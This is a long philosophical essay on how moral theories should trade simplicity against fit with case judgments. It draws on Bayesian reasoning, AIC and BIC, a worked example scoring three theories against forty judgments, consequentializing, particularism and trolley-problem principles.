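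In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) defends a single principle on practical grounds. His example is the rule consequentialism of Brad Hooker, who holds roughly that acts are wrong if they break the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Hooker uses this principle to justify familiar duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, without trying to persuade anyone to abandon the convictions behind them.

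Brand-Ballard thinks a single principle is most helpful when people ask whether the basic duties support some further duty. Suppose a woman learns that she carries a gene for a serious disease, and wonders whether she has a duty to warn a cousin she has never met. A pluralist has to judge whether the duty to help others covers the case, and how much that duty weighs against any promise of secrecy to the rest of the family. A rule consequentialist asks whether people would do better under a rule requiring such warnings. That question may be hard to answer, but people who disagree about the answer are investigating the same question.

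Brand-Ballard adds that pluralists cannot easily dismiss this advantage, because they usually point to benefits of the same kind when they defend general principles against particularists, who think that moral judgment does not need principles. He also cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks it would be odd if scientific principles became unreliable exactly where human powers of observation fail. By analogy, moral principles that work in clear cases may also hold in hard ones, where intuition gives no clear answer.

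This defends Hooker well against the charge that he merely has a taste for tidiness, but it does not show that a theory with one principle is more likely to be true. Alan Thomas, a critic of Hooker, said it would be a surprising coincidence if all our ethical beliefs stemmed from a single principle, and by Thomas's account Hooker agreed that it was surprising. Because Hooker tries to match the usual duties, he needs simplicity only to break ties between theories that fit about equally well, which is also the only role Powers gives it. Utilitarians who want to overturn common judgments need a stronger argument for simplicity.

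Some philosophers think that simplicity is not a virtue, and that theories should be modest, coherent, unifying and predictive. "Everything is permissible" is about as simple as a moral theory can be, and nobody counts its shortness in its favor. Newton's law was good because it unified many observations and predicted new ones. These philosophers can still warn against overfitting, since the clause about footbridges unifies nothing. They can also accept a long theory if every part helps to explain something. This view seems to preserve most of what people want from simplicity in ethics, but it gives no reason to prefer a shorter theory when a longer one explains and predicts equally well.

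### The complexity of what people value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has argued that no short formula captures human values. Evolution selected only for the spread of genes, but it gave people many separate motives, including love, curiosity, hunger, playfulness and a sense of fairness, which they came to care about for their own sake. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition, he suggests, might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. He worries that people might give a powerful machine a simple goal and lose most of what they care about.

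This is a strong argument about what people value, but a simple theory of right action can accommodate it. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, distinguishes pluralism about basic obligations, such as Ross's, from pluralism about value. Someone who thinks that knowledge, friendship and pleasure are all good in themselves can still believe that we have only one basic obligation, to bring about as much good as possible. Such a theory has one principle of action and a complicated account of goodness. It also needs a way to compare the goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes as a difficulty for pluralists.

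Whether the complexity of human motives extends to what is *right* depends on metaethics. A realist can accept Yudkowsky's account of these motives but deny that they reveal moral truth. Evolution also gave people a preference for their own group, which a realist might regard as a shared bias. A simple moral theory could then be correct even if it fits human motives badly. But if what is right depends on what people care about, a theory that omits most of it is probably wrong. Using the complexity of value as an argument against utilitarianism therefore requires a view about where moral truth comes from, as well as a view about evolution.

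### What there is to fit if there is no moral truth

Zhao uses "moral realism" more broadly than usual, counting as a realist anyone who believes in moral truths in a demanding sense, even if those truths depend on human attitudes. Anti-realists, in his usage, deny that there are any such truths. They include error theorists, who think that all moral claims rest on a false presupposition, and non-cognitivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts.

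Zhao's central claim is that a theorist who overrules many case judgments for the sake of a simple theory needs realism in this broad sense. A realist can justify overruling them by saying that the simple theory is more likely than the judgments to match the moral facts. Anti-realists can't give this justification, so Zhao considers three substitutes for it.

The anti-realist might say that simple theories are more convenient. Zhao replies that people make most everyday moral judgments effortlessly, while a utilitarian may have to calculate the consequences of many possible acts. It is also unclear how to weigh convenience against fit. Realists can compare simplicity and fit by how much each raises the probability that a theory is true, but nobody knows how many case judgments a theory may fail to match in return for being easier to use. Perhaps the answer is none, in which case ease of use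 can only break ties between theories that fit equally well.

The anti-realist might instead offer a moral reason, such as Kagan's ban on dangling distinctions, which faces the difficulties already described. Or the reason might be personal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said he pursued general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao objects that moral verdicts also concern other people. One person shouldn't insist on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. Similarly, someone whose taste for tidy theories leads him to utilitarianism shouldn't condemn others for refusing to kill one person to save five.

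Some non-cognitivists, called quasi-realists, try to justify talk of moral truth without believing in moral facts. Zhao doubts that they can use the probabilistic argument. The argument requires degrees of belief in moral claims, both on their own and on the assumption that other moral claims hold. Disapproval can be stronger or weaker, but its strength seems to correspond to how wrong an act is rather than how sure the person is that it's wrong. He grants that quasi-realists might find a way around this.

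Zhao concludes that without realism moral philosophy "may have to leave everything roughly as it is", though he thinks it can still explain moral beliefs, or remove inconsistencies and distinctions that people reject on reflection. This could change moral views more than it may seem to. For example, a slaveholder who sees that he cannot defend the relevance of skin color may change his mind about slavery without believing in moral facts.

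### Carlsmith's answer to the same question

In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith compares moral theorizing to curve fitting. Someone who does whatever seems right in each case, without following any general principle, fits all of their own judgments perfectly. A statistician would call this overfitting, but overfitting is a fault because it leads away from the truth, and on the anti-realist view there is no moral truth to miss. People also don't usually need a principle to predict their own verdict on a new case, since they can consider the case and ask themselves.

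One answer is that some people simply like their values to be consistent. Carlsmith finds this inadequate, because philosophers treat consistency as a requirement and not as one preference among many. Consider three claims that many people accept:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two.

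Whatever a person's attitude to philosophy, the three can't all be true, and no one can have a policy that follows them all. But logic doesn't require treating similar cases alike or having few principles. If people care about these things only because they like them, he sees no reason why that liking should outweigh the children or the suit.

Another answer appeals to *money pumps*. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, she pays a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has A again and three dollars less. Carlsmith replies that she could notice the circle and commit herself to one option, and that such sequences seem rare in real life. To remove the circle, she would also have to give up one of three preferences that she really has, and she might gain more by spending her time on something else, such as practicing public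 speaking. Even if the money-pump argument succeeded completely, it would do little to support simple principles, because consistent preferences can be arbitrarily complicated.

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that systematic ethics helps people see what they are and what they could be, and then choose. The drowning-child claims form a combination of views that nobody can live by. Someone who declares all men equal while owning slaves can learn from a simple syllogism that his description of himself is false.

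Carlsmith's example of choosing is a person who is horrified by a dog's suffering in a cage but indifferent to a pig's. The person looks for a pattern and finds that the best fit is that these reactions follow whichever animals the surrounding culture happens to favor. But Carlsmith thinks the fit does not settle what to do next. The person can accept the pattern, or decide that suffering was what mattered about the dog and stop eating pork, even while still feeling nothing for the pig.

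Self-knowledge is a good reason to look for principles, but a weak reason to expect or demand simple ones. Carlsmith admires total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, for knowing what they stand for. He thinks that friends who retreat to "it's a mess" lose some of that self-knowledge. A short description of one's values is easier to examine, but he warns against distorting oneself to fit it, and says that examining one's life competes with other goods.

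People may also simplify their values for less respectable reasons. Philosophers may win status for short theories that match many intuitions. Anyone may want values that neighbors can recognize and approve. The habit of preferring simplicity, which serves well for beliefs about the world, may carry over to values, where it may have no use. Such motives would explain why simple theories attract people, but they would not be evidence for the theories. A more respectable reason is that people can reason explicitly only with values they can state, and they can handle only fairly short statements.

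### Which reasons survive on which view

The three reasons for simplicity fare differently as views about moral truth change.

| View of moral truth | Simple theories are likelier to be true | Simple theories predict better when judgments are noisy | Simple theories are easier to use and agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts are part of nature | Plausible, if ethics resembles physics more than biology | Yes | Yes, as a practical aid |
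| Moral facts lie outside nature | Depends on initial expectations, with little help from science | Yes | Yes, as a practical aid |
| Moral truths depend on human attitudes | Doubtful, if those attitudes are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks | Yes, when people misjudge what they care about | Yes, as a practical aid |
| There are no moral truths | Does not apply | Only for predicting a person's own settled attitudes | Yes, but mainly to break ties |

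The statistical reason still applies in the last row because people's verdicts can be unsteady by their own standards. Respondents rated throwing the switch much worse when they had seen Footbridge first, and hardly anyone wants the order of two stories to decide what they approve of. An anti-realist can treat a single verdict on Switch as a noisy reading of a more stable attitude, and refuse to add a clause for every fluctuation. That attitude could be the average of the verdicts a person would give today if the cases came in different orders. This avoids the objection Carlsmith would raise to defining it as what someone "would think on reflection", which is that reflection could lead almost anywhere and people partly choose where it ends. The anti-realist then has a reason to ignore noise, but no reason to override a judgment that stays the same in every order and that the person still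 endorses after seeing where it came from.

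## Weighing fit against complexity, with a worked example

Anyone who gives simple theories an advantage has to decide how large it should be. Adding one clause to a theory may be worthwhile if it makes the theory agree with one more case judgment, but adding three clauses for the same gain may not be. Statisticians have several ways of trading fit against complexity, and these can give different answers for the same data.

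### Prior times likelihood

The Bayesian rule multiplies two numbers for each theory. The *prior* is the probability someone gives the theory before considering the case judgments. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting exactly those judgments if the theory is true. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior* probabilities of the theories given the judgments.

A moral theory has no likelihood until we add an assumption about error. Utilitarianism implies that pushing the man in Footbridge is right, but not how many people will think so. Hanson therefore pairs every curve with an account of how observations deviate from it, and scores the pair. A utilitarian who thinks people misjudge Footbridge 90% of the time expects the common verdict just as strongly as a Kantian who thinks they judge it correctly 90% of the time. That verdict therefore can't separate the two views,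 and the choice depends on how plausible each account of error was beforehand.

The evidence in such a calculation is that somebody gave a verdict. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) uses the example of a trusted person who reports that it is wrong to throw the switch in a trolley case. The listener learns for certain only that the person said so. But that report is more likely if Kantian deontology is true than if utilitarianism is, so the listener should become more confident in deontology and less confident in utilitarianism.

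Beckstead thinks likelihoods raise no deep philosophical problem, because they follow once someone specifies the theory, the error and the observations. Priors need judgment because they depend on background information, how much someone values simplicity or explanatory power, and hunches, such as the guess that terrible-tasting things are bad for you.

### Forty judgments and three theories

Suppose a philosopher compares three theories against 40 case judgments. Theory A has one clause, "do whatever makes people best off", and conflicts with ten judgments. Theory B has five clauses, including rules against killing people as a means and against breaking promises, and conflicts with three judgments, all among A's ten. Theory C has 13 clauses and conflicts with none. It needs eight more clauses than B to remove three conflicts because most of its new exceptions conflict with a judgment that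 B already matched, and so need exceptions of their own.

We can measure both fit and complexity in bits, where each bit halves a probability. Suppose the philosopher thinks each clause makes a theory 16 times less probable in advance, as if she had to pick it from 16 equally plausible candidates. Each clause then adds 4 bits of complexity, since 2⁴ = 16.

Now let e be the probability that a judgment is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent. If a theory is true, a judgment that agrees with it had probability 1 − e, and a judgment that conflicts with it had probability e. Each conflict therefore makes the theory's likelihood smaller by a factor of (1 − e)/e, which costs log₂((1 − e)/e) bits. That is about 4.25 bits if 5% of judgments are wrong and 2 bits if 20% are. For a theory with k clauses and m conflicts,

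total cost = 4k + m × log₂((1 − e)/e).

The theory with the lowest total is the most probable.

| Theory | Clauses | Conflicts | Total if 5% of judgments are wrong | Total if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 46.5 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 32.7 | 26 |
| C | 13 | 0 | 52 | 52 |

At an error rate of 5%, B scores 13.7 bits better than A, which makes it about 14,000 times as probable. At 20%, A scores 2 bits better and is four times as probable as B. The two tie at an error rate of about 17%. C scores best only if the rate is below about 0.06%, or one wrong judgment in 1,600.

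We can also compare the theories with the number of conflicts we would expect from a true theory. If 5% of judgments are wrong, a true theory will conflict with about two of the 40, so B's three conflicts are unremarkable. The chance that a true theory would conflict with ten or more, as A does, is about 1 in 50,000. The chance that all 40 judgments are right is 13%, so C has probably turned at least one mistake into a clause. If 20% of judgments are wrong, a true theory will conflict with about eight, so A's ten conflicts look normal and B has probably followed some of the errors.

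The experiments on order give a rough idea of the error rate for hard cases. The 21-point gap in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study implies that at least about 21% of people would compare Switch and Footbridge differently if they saw them in the other order. Each of these people is wrong in one of the two orders, so the error rate for this comparison, averaged over both orders, is at least about 10.5%. At that rate B is still more probable than A, but only by a factor of about 50. The rate may be lower for other cases, since trolley cases are probably harder to judge than most, but it may also be higher, since answers that don't change with order can still be wrong.

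The result also depends on the penalty for each clause. At an error rate of 5%, B wins if the penalty is between about 1.6 and 7.4 bits. If the philosopher had picked each clause from a thousand candidates, the penalty would be about 10 bits and A would win.

### More error gives the prior more weight

As the change from B to A illustrates, the more error someone expects in the data, the more the prior should count. Hanson and Beckstead both state this general result, and Beckstead explains it with two extreme cases. A scientist who gets her readings from God can reject any hypothesis that doesn't fit them exactly. A scientist whose instrument shows "6" whatever happens learns nothing from it and has to rely on her prior beliefs. In the formula for the total cost, the penalty for a conflict falls to zero as the error rate approaches 50%, so only the clauses count.

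Beckstead applies this to people who are undecided between moral theories. Suppose someone is torn between the doctrine of double effect and a more complicated set of rules, like Frances Kamm's, that fits intuitions better. If she learns that intuitions are less reliable than she thought, she may have reason to move a long way toward the doctrine. Similarly, someone torn between rule consequentialism and a pluralistic theory with more adjustable parameters may have reason to move toward rule consequentialism. A person who is surprised enough by the extent of shared error might even move toward act consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best results. Beckstead doesn't say how far anyone should move, because that would require priors, a list of observations and a much more precise account of error.

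This argument helps simple theories only if the prior favors them. Hanson notes that people who start out strongly favoring certain principles, and who expect large, correlated errors in intuitions, will end up with those same principles. These could be utilitarian principles or an absolute ban on killing. The prior may also rest partly on intuition. Beckstead thinks that judgments about general principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. So if someone finds utilitarianism plausible because it seems obvious to her that only well-being matters, evidence of moral error should make her doubt that as well as her verdict on Footbridge. Expected error is a good argument for utilitarianism if the theory's advantage comes from its simplicity, but a much weaker one if it comes from the appeal of its central idea.

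Shared bias can change the result as much as a higher error rate can. Suppose that the seven judgments that B matches and A doesn't are about variations on Footbridge, and that one cause makes them all right or all wrong. They then count as one conflict, which leaves A with four. At an error rate of 5%, A's total falls from 46.5 to 21 bits, while B's stays at 32.7. B's four extra clauses add 16 bits and now save only about 4 by avoiding that one conflict.

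A critic of A might say that it misses a whole section of the curve, not just a few stray points. Beckstead accepts that this would be a serious objection if the errors in our intuitions were independent. But our intuitions about close variants of a case probably share their errors, so he thinks a critic's objection would be much stronger if it used several different kinds of counterexample.

A philosopher can also distrust one area of judgment more than others, as Hanson does with health care. Suppose the seven judgments are independent after all but concern medical treatment, and the philosopher thinks 20% of medical judgments and 5% of the rest are wrong. A's total is then 30.7 and B's is 32.7, so A wins, although she trusts the other 33 judgments as much as before. Hanson points out that even a complicated curve will look simpler where it crosses a region of suspect data. Distrusting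 one area can lead to a theory as simple as utilitarianism, but it doesn't have to.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

In practice, moral philosophers often invent a clause only after seeing the case that seems to need it, so they can't have given the resulting theory a prior in advance. Vallinder argues that someone who has never thought of a claim has no degree of belief in it, not even a low or vague one, and that the standard Bayesian rule doesn't specify what she should do when she first thinks of it.

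One proposed rule is that new ideas shouldn't change the relative odds of old ones. If A was four times as probable as B before somebody suggested theory D, it should still be four times as probable afterward. Vallinder takes a counterexample from Stefánsson and Steele. A man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He can now reasonably think an affair much less likely, without reducing his probability that she is overworked to the same degree.

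Something similar can happen with moral theories. Suppose someone believes in a list of separate duties mainly because she can't see how else to explain why breaking promises is wrong. If she then learns of rule consequentialism, she may lose more confidence in the list than in act utilitarianism, which never explained this well.

She could reserve some probability in advance for "none of the theories I know". But she would need to know how probable the 40 judgments are if none of those theories is true, and she can't work this out for a theory she can't describe. Vallinder concludes that rationality constrains people's beliefs much less when they think of new possibilities than when they learn new facts. People who seek reflective equilibrium are constantly thinking of new principles and cases, so two of them could treat a new theory quite differently without either being irrational.

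### Two formulas that need no explicit prior

Statisticians often compare models with formulas that don't ask for a prior. Two of the best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting parameter values. In both formulas, the model with the lowest score is best.

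A fitted model usually matches the data it was fitted to better than it will match new data. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, ln L overestimates, by about k on average, how well the model will predict new data of the same kind. Subtracting k corrects for this, and multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994) brought Akaike's result into philosophy. Forster and Sober argued that data can help us choose the form of a curve, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each candidate will predict. On the traditional view, that choice has to come from priors, a preference for simplicity or a background theory. Forster and Sober's argument gives a precise version of the statistical reason for simplicity, which doesn't assume that nature,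 or morality, is simple.

The statistician Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 as an approximation to a Bayesian comparison. It estimates how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. Its usual justification assumes that there are many observations, that no model starts out much more probable than the others, and that one of the candidates is true. AIC suits someone who wants useful approximations, as Powers does in ethics, while BIC suits someone looking for the exact moral law among a list of candidates.

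The next table applies both formulas to the 40 judgments at an error rate of 5%, counting each clause as a parameter and omitting a constant that is the same for all three theories. The second column converts the penalties to bits so that they can be compared.

| Method | Price of a clause | Conflicts a clause must remove to be worth adding | A | B | C | Best theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
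| AIC | 1.4 bits | 0.34 | 60.9 | 27.7 | 26.0 | C |
| BIC | 2.7 bits | 0.63 | 62.6 | 36.1 | 48.0 | B |
| Prior of 4 bits per clause | 4 bits | 0.94 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 52.0 | B |

The methods give different results because they penalize each added clause by different amounts. Going from A to B removes 1.75 conflicts per added clause, which is enough to offset the penalty under all three. Going from B to C removes only 0.375 per added clause, which is barely enough under AIC and not enough under the other two.

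C's narrow win under AIC isn't very convincing, because Akaike's correction is accurate for large samples and 40 observations are few for a model with 13 parameters. Statisticians often add a further penalty for small samples, 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). This raises C's score to 40.0 and B's to 29.4, so B again has the better score.

According to *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (2024), the justification for AIC also requires every candidate model to be a good approximation of the process that produced the data, which is often false. Moral theories are unlikely to meet this requirement. For example, if Kantian ethics is roughly right, act utilitarianism is not a good approximation of it in cases like Transplant.

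The error rate is another difficulty. The usual way to calculate L is to estimate the rate from each theory's own conflicts. C has no conflicts, so its estimated error rate would be zero, which implies that people never make moral errors. Evidence about the effects of order and wording suggests that they do, and a philosopher can use it to set the rate independently.

The most basic problem is that clauses are not numerical parameters. The slope of a line can take any value, and Akaike's proof relies on how estimates of such parameters behave as data accumulate. A clause is either in the theory or not, and no theorem shows that adding one improves the apparent fit by a fixed amount. If a philosopher searched a thousand possible exceptions for one that removed a conflict, the improvement in fit would mean very little. The totals here therefore illustrate how error and complexity affect the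 choice of a theory, but they don't measure how probable any real moral theory is.

### What counts as one clause

Counting parameters is an unreliable way to measure complexity, even for curves. Williamson points out that a wave has only three adjustable numbers, for its height, its frequency and its starting point. If the frequency is high enough, the wave goes up and down so often that it can pass through all sorts of data. It might even fit points that lie exactly on a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers. Without some reason to expect waves, any scientist would still choose the cubic. A mathematical trick for packing several numbers into one can also turn a model with any number of parameters into a model with just one.

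Williamson concludes that the number of parameters is a useful but unreliable sign of how easily a model can fit any data. Some moral principles are like the wave. "Do what a wise person would do" is a single clause, but it can match any set of verdicts if its defender can decide afterward what a wise person would do in each case.

A theory's author can also hide flexibility by describing the theory as fixed. For example, someone could take the cubic that best fits some data and present that one curve as a model. The curve has no adjustable parameters, because their values have already been chosen, so it gets a better AIC score than the family of cubics it came from, even though it fits no better than the best cubic in that family. Forster and Sober raised this difficulty themselves and called it the sub-family problem. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* describes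 it as a problem for any proposal that measures simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and reports their reply that a further theorem in Akaike's framework rules out this use of the formula.

Theory C's proponent could likewise claim that it is a single theory with nothing left to adjust. The natural reply is to ask how many other versions the proponent would have accepted if the 40 judgments had been different. Answering that requires knowing how the proponent built the theory, which its final wording doesn't reveal.

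Another measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest message that states a theory and then uses it to state the data. The totals in bits are roughly lengths of this kind, since a person could describe the 40 judgments by stating the clauses and then listing the exceptions. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* defends a Bayesian approach that uses such a measure, as an alternative to Forster and Sober's approach. Packing many numbers into one doesn't make a theory simpler by this measure, because writing out the combined number takes at least as much space. However, the length of a message depends on the language it is written in.

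Nelson Goodman's classic example, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, is the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", but only because the complexity is in the definition of "grue". A moral theorist could likewise define "foul" to mean "causing a death on a footbridge or in a hospital", and propose the short theory "act so that the fewest people die, but never do anything foul".

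Ordinary words can hide complexity too. Theory A has one clause, but it depends on what makes people well off. If this is pleasure, we have to decide how to compare a short intense pleasure with a long mild one. If it is getting what one wants, we have to decide whether misinformed wants count. If it is a list of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, the list needs weights. Each choice gives A some room to fit the judgments, but none is included in its count of clauses. If "welfare" contained four hidden clauses, A would need 20 bits before counting any conflicts with the judgments, as many as B.

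Not all of this complexity counts against A. Williamson points out that every theory of meaning in linguistics has to give a meaning to every word, so the complexity this adds cancels out when people compare rival theories. Theory B presumably includes a duty to help others, so it also needs an account of welfare. A utilitarian and a follower of Ross can therefore set that account aside and compare only the clauses about promises, gratitude and harm that one theory has and the other lacks. This won't work if the two theories use different accounts of welfare, or if one relies on its account much more heavily than the other.

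Williamson doubts that anyone can literally count the parameters of most philosophical theories, because deciding what counts as an independent parameter takes too many semi-arbitrary choices. A theory's length isn't a safe guide to its complexity either. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief has only three conditions, but Williamson suspects it of overfitting, partly because the conditions have so little to do with one another.

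### Rewriting rival theories as consequentialism

*Consequentializing* is a general technique for turning other moral theories into forms of consequentialism with the same verdicts. The clause about means forbids pushing the man in Footbridge, even though fewer people would die if he were pushed. A consequentialist can match this verdict by ranking the outcome in which the bystander kills someone as a means below the outcome in which the trolley kills five. "Bring about the best outcome" then implies that the bystander must not push.

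The ranking has to depend on who is acting. Suppose the bystander could stop five other people from each killing someone as a means, but only by killing one person as a means himself. The original clause still forbids him to kill. If such killings were equally bad whoever committed them, a consequentialist would have to recommend one to prevent five. So the new theory has to rank a killing by the bystander as worse, from his own standpoint, than five killings by others. It may also have to rank a killing by him now as worse than several by him later.

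James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both defended rewriting theories in this way. Dreier argued that nearly any moral view can take this form, so the more important division is between theories that give everyone the same aims and those that give different people different aims. Portmore thinks the rewritten theories avoid consequentialism's unwelcome verdicts while keeping its attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome.

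Consequentializing creates a problem for anyone who weighs fit against complexity. The original theory and its rewritten version agree about every case, so they have the same likelihood on any set of judgments, and only the prior can separate them. A prior based on the number of basic principles seems to favor the rewritten version, which has just one, even though that version is no simpler, because its ranking of outcomes contains every clause of the original theory.

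One response is to treat the two versions as the same theory in different words and to assign both the complexity of the shortest clear statement. This seems right if all that matters is which acts are right, but the versions explain their verdicts differently. In the original theory, pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a tool, while in the rewritten one it is wrong because it leads to a worse outcome from the bystander's standpoint. Marius Baumann compares such pairs to rival scientific theories that imply all the same observations. On his view they are genuine rivals, and choosing between them requires judging which explanation is better. Counting conflicts or clauses will not help with that judgment.

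### A clause for every case

*Particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy distrust general principles because a feature that counts in favor of one act can count against another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, for example, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

In terms of curve fitting, particularism looks like the limit in which every case has its own clause. In the example, a list of the 40 verdicts would take 160 bits, and it could never score better than C, because C matches the same verdicts with 13 clauses. If 5% of judgments are wrong, the list will also contain about two errors.

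Hanson describes how someone could end up near this position. If her prior doesn't favor simple theories, she will rank theories by their likelihoods alone and prefer those that match the most judgments. If she also expects errors in intuition to be small or rare, almost nothing will persuade her to overrule a judgment about a case. Hanson cites Dancy as thinking that we ought not to doubt such intuitions.

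A particularist can object that a list of verdicts misrepresents the view. Particularists think a person with good judgment can see what matters in a new case, much as people recognize a friend's face without a formula. That skill can succeed on new cases even if the person can't state any clauses. The objection seems fair, but someone with a skill can still be biased. Particularists would need some way to find out which of their judgments are wrong, and they can't do it by looking for ones that don't fit a general pattern.

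Some positions fall between a short list of principles and a separate verdict on every case. Hanson allows that a "curve" in ethics might be a set of verdicts on *prototypical* cases, together with a sense of which considerations matter most in the cases between them. The bioethicist John Arras has described this kind of approach in medicine, where doctors and ethicists compare a new patient's situation with well-understood earlier ones. Such a theory predicts verdicts on new cases, and it can ignore a judgment that disagrees with those on all the cases around it. Its complexity comes partly from the prototypes, which are easy to count, and partly from the judgments about which cases are similar, which are as hard to count as the hidden parts of "welfare".

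## Accepting an unwelcome verdict or adding an exception

Even a well-chosen theory will usually conflict with some judgment that its defender holds strongly. She can accept the theory's verdict, add a clause that gives the verdict she wanted, narrow the theory's scope so that it gives no verdict on such cases, or suspend judgment and leave the conflict unresolved.

Philosophers differ in whether they first try accepting an unwelcome verdict or adding an exception. Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, places them on a spectrum from bullet biters, who accept whatever a simple principle implies, to particularists, who distrust any theory that differs greatly from their judgments about cases. Utilitarians are the most famous bullet biters, but he also counts principled Kantians. Kant wrote that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

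### What a simple theory leaves out

Act utilitarianism implies that the doctor in Transplant should kill his patient if this would leave people better off overall. Defenders often reply that it wouldn't, because the news would get out and frighten people away from hospitals. Suppose that discovery would lead to 500 deaths. Killing the patient saves a net four lives, so the theory implies that the doctor should refrain if the chance of discovery is above 0.8% and kill if it is below. Hardly anyone who condemns the killing thinks its wrongness depends on the chance of discovery. The reply makes the theory match the usual verdict on real hospitals, but for a different reason, and the conflict returns if we stipulate that the killing will stay secret.

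In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart discussed H. J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff who can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man. Smart was unhappy that a utilitarian might have to approve of the framing, and hoped such situations would hardly ever arise, but he remained a utilitarian. He was inclined to reject the practice of testing general principles against feelings about particular cases.

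Act utilitarianism gives these verdicts because it considers only how well off everyone will be. It gives no intrinsic weight to the difference between killing one patient and letting five die, to the patient's claim to his own organs, or to what a doctor owes the people who trust him. These things can matter only through their effects on well-being, so a better measure of well-being won't reliably remove the conflict with our intuitions. If the intuitions that depend on them are sound, the theory underfits, and accepting its verdicts means accepting the underfit.

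Hedonism about well-being is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Robert Nozick tests this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with reality.

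Hedonism implies that two lives containing exactly the same experiences are equally good for the people who live them, even if one person has true beliefs, real achievements and real friends and the other does not. A hedonist can accept this, or can look for some other reason why people refuse to plug into the experience machine. People probably refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now return to real life. In one version nearly half chose to stay, which is surprising if people care a great deal about contact with reality.

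But Shelly Kagan describes a deceived businessman who dies content, wrongly believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. Many people think his life went worse than one that felt the same but in which these beliefs were true. De Brigard's explanation doesn't apply here, because nobody in the example has to give up a familiar life or trust a strange device. The hedonist still has to accept the unwelcome verdict that the two lives went equally well.

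### Kant's exception for husbands

Powers takes her example of an overfitted moral theory from Kant. He held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. This principle applies to persons regardless of sex, so it seems to condemn a marriage in which the husband commands and the wife obeys. But people around Kant took such marriages for granted. A theorist who treated their verdict as data could match it by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way, though he did ask whether the arrangement conflicted with the equality of the partners.

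She thinks such a clause is harmful in several ways. It is ad hoc, because nothing supports it except the verdict that prompted it. It suggests a moral connection between being a wife and owing obedience, where none exists. A theory that contains it will also imply that inequality in income, reproduction and public life is acceptable. Finally, the clause hides the faulty judgment, because without it the conflict with the principle would have been a reason to reexamine the marriage customs.

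Powers says that the best objection to Kant is simply that the inequality is wrong. Kant didn't see that, so she suggests that the form of the theory could have warned him. This is a good suggestion, but noticing an ad hoc clause may not have been enough. The clause implies that women should have no vote, and Kant did deny them the status of active citizens, as most of his contemporaries would have. The clause would also have passed a test on further judgments by the same people, because a shared bias made those judgments consistent and a test for noise doesn't detect shared bias.

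Kant's explanation was easier to attack. He wrote that the husband's authority rests on his natural superiority in promoting the common interest of the household, a factual claim that anyone could have checked against the widows who ran farms and businesses.

### Principles for the trolley

Philosophers have tried for decades to find a principle that permits turning the trolley and forbids pushing the man. The table gives rough versions of some well-known proposals.

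| Principle | Verdicts it matches | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foot (1967): the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them | A tram driver may steer toward one person instead of five, since he will kill somebody either way; the doctor may not kill his patient | It seems to forbid a passenger or bystander to turn the trolley, because he would harm one person in order to help five |
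| Thomson (1976): one may redirect a threat by doing something to the threat, but not by doing something to a person | A passenger may turn the trolley, but nobody may push the man | It is unclear about someone who topples the man by shaking the handrail he is leaning on |
| Thomson (1985): one may make a threat to five people threaten one instead, unless the means would infringe a serious right of that person | The same verdicts, and the handrail | It needs an account of which rights are serious enough |
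| Kamm (2007): the greater good, or something that amounts to it, may cause a lesser harm, but a mere means to the good may not | The same verdicts, and a ban on stopping the trolley with a bomb that would also kill a bystander | It needs an account of when an event amounts to the good and when it only causes it |

For Kamm, the trolley's turning away amounts to the rescue of the five, because nothing further has to happen for them to be safe. The bomb is only a means of rescuing them, so her principle forbids using it if it will also kill a bystander. The simpler clause against killing a person as a means would allow it, because the bystander's death does nothing to stop the trolley.

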